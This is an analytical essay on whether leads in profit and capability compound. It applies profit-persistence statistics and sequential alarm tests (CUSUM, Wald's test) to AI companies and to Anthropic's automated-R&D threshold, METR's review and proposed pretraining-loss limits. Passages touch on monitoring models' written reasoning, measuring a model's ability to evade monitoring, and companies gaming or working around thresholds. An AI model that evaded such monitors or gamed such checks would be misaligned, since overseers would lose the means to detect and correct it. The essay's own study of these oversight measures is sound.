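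Yearly estimates of φ are often around 0.4, which gives a half-life of nine months. For food manufacturers in five European countries, they range from 0.06 in Belgium to 0.23 in Britain. Banks in 65 countries averaged 0.42, and a study of 33 OECD countries found values from 0.42 to 0.89. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French followed more than 2,000 listed American firms over 32 years and found that the gap between a firm's profitability and its normal level closed by about 38 percent a year. Hirsch (2018), in *Successful in the Long Run*, combined 36 papers and found moderate persistence, along with signs that statistically significant results were more likely to be published.

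Most of these estimates are probably too low, because the small-sample bias in φ affects them as well. With 20 yearly readings, a true φ of 0.53 gives an average estimate of 0.4. The true half-life would then be 13 months instead of nine, which is still short.

The lasting part of the profit matters more for concentration. Using a more flexible method, John Cable and Richard Jackson found that about 60 percent of the British companies they studied had abnormal profits that didn't erode in the long run. Companies that survive for decades might be unusually strong, which would make profits look more persistent than they are. But Adelina Gschwandtner examined 72 companies that had dropped out of the American record and found that some had been on course to earn well above the average.

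### Rising shares and entrenched leaders

Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) found in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* that the share of corporate assets held by the largest 1 percent of American corporations rose from about 70 percent in the early 1930s to about 97 percent in recent data. Random growth could produce that rise without any company having an advantage. If growth follows Gibrat's law and company sizes are lognormal, yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.33 would be enough. Small firms often have shocks that large, but the largest firms usually grow more steadily, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation.

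Evidence that tracks particular leaders is more informative. Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon studied American industries over 40 years in *From Good to Bad Concentration?* (2019). In the 1990s, concentration came with tougher price competition and more productive leaders. After 2000, leaders became more entrenched, prices rose and productivity grew more slowly.

The trend also depends on how the analyst defines a market. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021), in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, found that concentration had risen nationally but fallen locally, because large chains opened branches in places where other firms already operated. A customer could therefore have more choice even as the national leader's share grew.

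### What Anthropic's quarters can show

AI companies have much shorter records. Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. Growth over the previous quarter fell from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. Those growth rates imply the figures for the first two quarters of 2026:

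| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| First, 2026 | about $4.7 billion | |
| Second, 2026 | about $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | $17 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. That is 2.5 in natural logs, more than twelve times a yearly shock of 0.20, so it can't be ordinary luck under Gibrat's law. The company was clearly in a period of fast growth, but the figures don't show how long it will last.

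The slowdown is hard to interpret. Revenue also rose by less in dollars, about $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion, as it would on a logistic curve past its inflection point. But the second quarter may have been exceptional. Growth averaged about 84 percent a quarter from the third quarter of 2025 to the first of 2026, and the latest rate is closer to that average than to the second quarter's 144 percent.

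A simple test shows how little four growth rates can establish. It assumes that growth was the same in each of the two quarters before the second quarter of 2026, which may make the record look steadier than it was. The latest rate is 1.7 standard errors below the average of the three earlier ones. With only three earlier rates to estimate the noise, a drop in growth must reach 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5 percent level. Revenue itself would have had to fall by about 10 percent in the quarter to reach that threshold.

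The next accounts will help somewhat. If growth stays at 47 percent, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $25 billion. If log growth keeps shrinking by the same proportion as last time, it will be about $20 billion. Given the noise in the earlier growth rates, an analyst choosing between these two paths would be wrong about 25 percent of the time after one more quarter and 12 percent after two.

A slowdown at one company also doesn't show that its lead is fading, because whether a lead grows depends on both companies' growth rates. In early 2026, Todd put Anthropic's growth at about 10 times a year and OpenAI's at 3 to 4 times. At 47 percent a quarter, Anthropic would grow 4.7 times a year. If OpenAI were still growing 3.5 times a year, Anthropic would still be gaining on it, but the ratio between them would rise by only a third a year instead of almost tripling. A December headline in Fortune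 described OpenAI's growth rate as reportedly stagnating, and if so, Anthropic would be gaining faster than that.

Profits aren't yet much use for testing persistence, because Mueller's method needs a profit rate that has had time to settle. Anthropic, for example, made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

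### Users, leaders and open models

User counts, by contrast, show no sign that the leader is pulling away. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026 in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Google's Gemini app went from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion over about the same period, PPC Land reported from Alphabet's figures. Each grew by about half, so the ratio between them barely changed. However, weekly and monthly counts aren't comparable, and OpenAI's later figure may cover more than ChatGPT.

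According to nostalgebraist, the lead in capability has passed from OpenAI to Anthropic. One change of leader in about three years is weak evidence of how often the lead will change. If changes occur at random at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about one in 120 years to almost two a year.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by some months. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. By 3 December it led the open-weight models on an index by the tester Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. A six-month lag equals 7.5 points on a capabilities index when the leader gains 15 points a year, and 14.5 points when it gains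 29 a year, as Anthropic recently has.

### Feedback against imitation

Whether an AI company's lead compounds depends on two rates. Feedback adds to the lead because a better model speeds up the leader's research, and imitation reduces it because rivals learn to match what the leader has done. If both effects are proportional to the log lead x, then

dx/dt = (g − m)·x

where g is the strength of feedback and m the speed of imitation. The lead's yearly φ is e^(g−m). If rivals can close half of any gap in six months, m is 1.39. The lead then compounds only if a 10 percent advantage in capability raises the leader's growth by more than about 14 percentage points a year.

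A modest increase in feedback can turn a fading lead into a growing one. Raising g from 1.2 to 1.6 raises the quarterly φ from 0.95 to 1.05. The resulting paths are nearly the same as the two in the earlier example of a firm ahead by 22 percent. In that example, with noise of 0.20, even an analyst who knew everything else picked the wrong path almost a quarter of the time after eight quarters.

Several features of AI could make g larger or m smaller. METR thinks AI probably caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, and more capable models would strengthen that effect. Companies also have unreleased models, whose behaviour rivals can't copy because they can't use them. The cost of computing may keep out competitors too. Anthropic's filing listed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, though such commitments could also weaken the leader if demand falls short.

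Other evidence suggests that rivals can imitate the leaders. Anthropic appears to have used large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did and to have gained a similar speed-up. Chinese developers almost closed the gap with the best American models in a year. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers, and companies that buy access to a model through an API can often switch supplier without rebuilding their products. If customers do switch easily, a lead in capability may bring little lasting profit, with the gains going to customers or chipmakers instead.

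AI could also concentrate wealth even if no AI company stays ahead for long. Earnings usually stabilise the distribution of wealth, as Peters found, because they let people without assets build some. If machines take over much of the work, this effect weakens and returns on assets matter more. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a population in which people earn persistently different returns and younger people replace older ones who die. The richest 1 percent ended up with about 12 percent of wealth when the spread of returns was 0.03, 24 percent when it was 0.05, and 39 percent when it was 0.07.

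In each of these simulations, inequality rose, then settled at a high level. That stability depends partly on people dying and others replacing them, but companies have no fixed lifespan. A company could keep growing relative to its rivals for as long as it earned higher returns than they did.

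## Setting an alarm that leaves time to act

Detecting a compounding lead is useful only if somebody can still do something about it. Two delays come first: the detection delay, and the response time, which runs from the alarm until action takes effect. The quantity keeps growing through both, so

growth before action takes effect = 2^((detection delay + response time) / doubling time)

Over two delays of six months each, a quantity that doubles every four months grows to 8 times its starting size, while one that doubles every seven months grows to about 3.3 times.

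The formula also gives the total time available for detection and response. If the most growth anyone will accept is fourfold and the doubling time is four months, that total is eight months. A six-month response leaves two months for detection, but the CUSUM took nearly eight months to detect a fall in doubling time from seven months to four, even with the old trend known exactly.

If the doubling time is itself shrinking, the formula is too optimistic. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The quantity then grows 17-fold in a year, instead of 8-fold with a constant doubling time.

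An economic lead leaves more time to act but may take much longer to detect. The firm whose log lead grew 5 percent a quarter had 2.7 times its rival's sales when the CUSUM alarm went off after 33 quarters. If a competition case then took three years, the firm would have 6 times its rival's sales by the time a remedy took effect.

### When to stop collecting evidence

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how inspectors could test as few items as possible before accepting or rejecting a batch of military supplies. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the analyst keeps the same running total of log likelihood ratios as in the CUSUM, but lets it fall below zero. The analyst stops and decides when the total reaches one of two thresholds:

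upper = ln((1 − β)/α)

lower = ln(β/(1 − α))

Here α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm and β the acceptable probability of a miss.

Suppose a quantity doubles every seven months or every four, and random shocks of 0.1 in logs disturb its growth each month. A month with growth of 0.20 adds 0.47 to the total, and a month with growth of 0.10 subtracts 0.27. With α at 5 percent and β at 10 percent, the thresholds are 2.89 and −2.25. If growth is fast, the test takes about ten months on average to reach a decision, while a test with a fixed number of readings needs 16 for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average at either growth rate. An unlucky run can still last longer than the fixed test.

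The costs of each mistake should determine α and β. Let F be the cost of acting needlessly and M the extra cost of failing to act when growth really is runaway. If the probability of runaway growth is p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)·F and the expected cost of not acting is p·M. Anyone who must decide now should act when p/(1 − p) is above F/M. The evidence needed therefore depends on the probability before the data, p₀:

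likelihood ratio needed = (F/M)·(1 − p₀)/p₀

| Probability before the data | M equal to F | M five times F | M twenty times F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

A value below 1 means acting is worthwhile before any data arrive. Waiting for another reading also adds a loss, which is the same for every reading in Wald's theory. When the quantity compounds, each month of waiting adds a larger loss than the month before, so the analyst should accept weaker evidence as time passes.

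### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a competition agency monitors 1,000 leading firms, and 20 of them have a lead that compounds. Its test has a power of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, so it flags 16 of the 20 and 49 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about 25 percent, are correct.

With a stricter test that has a false alarm rate of 1 percent and a power of 60 percent, 55 percent of alarms would be correct, but the test would miss eight compounding firms instead of four. If 100 of the 1,000 firms were compounding, 64 percent of the original test's alarms would be correct.

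A second alarm from independent data would raise the probability from 25 to 84 percent. If the second test has the same errors as the first, for example because both use the same benchmarks, the probability stays at 25 percent.

AI research has no large set of earlier cases to count, so the base rate there is a matter of judgment. The record includes one near-doubling in the pace of progress that probably came from the shift to reasoning models rather than from compounding growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024 and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. An alarm based only on pace would have nearly gone off then.

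### Checking every month

If an analyst reruns a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate after every reading and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14 percent by the fifth check, 19 percent by the tenth and 25 percent by the twentieth, and it approaches 100 percent as the checks continue.

Clinical trials face the same problem, because doctors want to stop early if a treatment clearly works. A common solution is to plan the number of checks and make each one stricter. With five checks, a cut-off of about 1.6 percent at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent. But monitoring AI progress has no planned end, so the number of checks can't be set in advance.

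Other tests stay valid no matter when the analyst stops. The simplest works like a bet. The analyst starts with $1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new reading. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who makes fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. An analyst who sounds the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, regardless of how often they look or whether a disappointing result leads them to collect more data.

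The analyst doesn't have to know the new growth rate either. Splitting a dollar evenly between bets on a four-month and a five-month doubling time is still a fair bet. If the true doubling time is four months, the split delays the alarm by at most about two and a half months in the example above.

Without the split, the alarm comes after about eleven months if growth was fast from the start. If the speed-up follows a year of ordinary growth, the dollar will typically have shrunk to about 4 cents, and winning back the losses takes another year, which brings the delay to about 23 months. The CUSUM avoids this because its total can't fall below zero. Set to give one false alarm every 100 months on average, it would take about nine months. The delay formula gives 17 months for the same shocks because it uses a stricter threshold, ln 100, at which false alarms are several times rarer. But the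 CUSUM's false alarms continue for as long as it runs, so it suits cheap responses better than expensive ones.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains an alarm for AI research that speeds itself up. Cotra describes two conditions in the version that took effect on 8 July. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

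Both conditions favour an early alarm. "Expect" lets the company act on a forecast, and "plausible" means it doesn't have to prove what caused the speed-up, which may take years. The baseline favours a later alarm, because the fastest earlier rate is harder to double than an average one. METR's 1.9-fold estimate, for example, fell to 1.4 when the estimate included all developers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to 15 July. Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold because it judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to the investor news service Webull, the company lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer measured gains in capability.

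On 5 November, METR, which had read the private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, giving a personal view a day later, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

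Anthropic's position changed within days. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a 10 November filing announced that the company had met it, based on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it called this judgment uncertain.

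If the July models had crossed the line, Anthropic announced it nearly four months later. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months would have slightly more than doubled in that time. METR found only that an earlier crossing was plausible, so the real delay may have been shorter.

The disagreement was partly about how to treat uncertainty near a threshold. If the errors behind METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 are roughly normal in logs, the probability that the true speed-up is above 2 is about 40 percent. A company that waits until it is 90 percent sure the speed-up is above 2 would need an estimate of about 2.5, while one that sounds the alarm unless it is 90 percent sure the speed-up is below 2 would act at about 1.6. A policy with a threshold of 2 should specify which rule applies.

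The threshold can also change. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between April and July. One change clarified what doubling the rate of progress meant, because readers had told Anthropic that the earlier wording was ambiguous. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change a threshold or find a way around it if a model crosses it but seems harmless. Mowshowitz also expects them to treat an obviously risky model as over the threshold even if it technically isn't, but would prefer them to honour thresholds in every case.

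### Limits based on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes an alarm that doesn't need an estimate of acceleration. Developers would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and agree not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. An example of such a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written chain of reasoning for signs of trouble.

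A limit on the level of loss needs only one accurate reading, while an alarm based on pace needs enough readings to estimate two slopes. Developers also know the loss before they begin reinforcement learning, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.876, and GPT-5.5's was similar. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about 13 months at the rate Cotra and Denain measured since February 2026, but eight years at the earlier rate. With METR's wider range for the speed-up, four to ten times, it would take between ten months and two years. The limit would still work if the forecast were wrong, but developers would have less time than they expected to reach the milestone.

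Kaplan sees three drawbacks to a limit on loss, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change it by altering the training or the format of the test. A limit would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

The figures support the first objection. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index were 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher, which is nearly a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace. A loss limit would have missed all of that progress. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

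Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token and would bring it closer to any fixed limit. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy.

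Davidmanheim and a commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, disagree about how easily companies could game the measure. Stein-Perlman thinks a company could raise its measured loss while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim accepts that a company could easily sabotage its results on a known dataset, but thinks most other measures are easier to game. Both think limiting pretraining alone would not be enough.

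Anthropic would rather combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The rule for combining them affects the error rates. With three independent measures, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate and 80 percent power, an alarm that sounds when any one crosses its threshold has a false alarm rate of 14 percent. If all three must cross their thresholds, the power falls to 51 percent.

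### Ways to gain time

The CUSUM example shows how much time each approach would gain. In it, the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the noise is 0.3, and the response takes six months, including four of preparation.

| Change to the alarm or response | Months until action takes effect | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 11 times |
| Weekly instead of monthly readings | 10.7 | 6 times |
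| Three series with independent errors | 11.3 | 7 times |
| Three series with error correlations of 0.5 | 12.7 | 9 times |
| Access to models two months before release | 11.7 | 8 times |
| Preparation starts at a weaker alarm | 12.1 | 8 times |
| Preparation finished in advance | 9.7 | 5 times |

More frequent readings help only if their errors are independent. Testing the same model every week on the same tasks would mostly repeat the same errors. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that above 16 hours, METR's old tasks could still identify a much more capable model but not measure it precisely. Extra readings in that range would have added little. The title of METR's November update describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

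Pooling has a similar limit, because capability measures share benchmarks. Combining companies can also blur a speed-up that affects only one of them.

Outsiders see a model only when its developer releases it, but the developer's staff may have been using it for months. Sharing internal data would give earlier warning, but would also give competitors a clearer picture of the developer's position. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures did this, but considered shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it. Anthropic made the opposite choice when it redacted much of METR's evidence.

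Measures of research inputs may give earlier warning than capability scores. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR asked for more leading indicators and criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. If AI's help takes three to six months to show up in scores, as dprkay guesses, a reliable measure of that help could trigger the alarm that much earlier. But the best-known figure, the twelvefold uplift staff reported in October, came from informal emoji polls, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

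Compute is easier to measure than research labour, but measuring it can miss improvements in how efficiently it is used. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks these improvements account for a large part of the recent acceleration. Stein-Perlman would still cap compute or, failing that, require a delay before companies deploy new models, and neither policy has to wait for an alarm.

Lowering the alarm threshold gains little time. In the table, an alarm with the lower threshold sounds falsely every 10 months instead of every 100, yet it comes only 1.6 months earlier, because most of the evidence arrives late. Preparing saves four months. A company could agree beforehand who decides on a pause, which training runs would stop and how outsiders would check. These steps take little effort and are easy to undo, so the company needs little evidence to justify them.

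Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, which Mowshowitz also quotes, projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. A six-month response starting in November 2026 would take up most of the time before mid-2027.

### The case against acting early

The agency that monitored 1,000 firms was wrong about three of every four it flagged. Breaking up or restricting the wrongly flagged firms would punish ordinary success, and people who see repeated false alarms may start to ignore alarms altogether. By the cost rule, acting on such an alarm makes sense only if a miss does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm.

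Delaying AI also has downsides, including later medical and scientific advances. If only one company slows down, it could lose its lead to rivals without giving anyone else much more time. METR's review also supports some restraint in responding. It found the July models' risk low even though they had plausibly crossed the threshold, so a disruptive response in July might have added little safety.

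Very high stakes can also make the statistics irrelevant. If a miss does twenty times as much harm as a false alarm and the probability of runaway growth is already 10 percent, the table of likelihood ratios favours action before any data arrive. Anyone who accepts those numbers should support a standing restriction. A better test would not settle a disagreement about the relative harm or the starting probability.

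A pause may also be harder to reverse than it looks. Stein-Perlman argues that researchers would keep finding better methods while a limit on models was in force, so capability could jump when the limit ended or a rival stole the methods. Lorica notes that Anthropic has the same concern about a limit on loss. Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe, so a company that paused on weak evidence might lack the strong evidence it needed to start again. Given the same uncertainty, Davidmanheim would instead stop all training until developers had agreed on rules.
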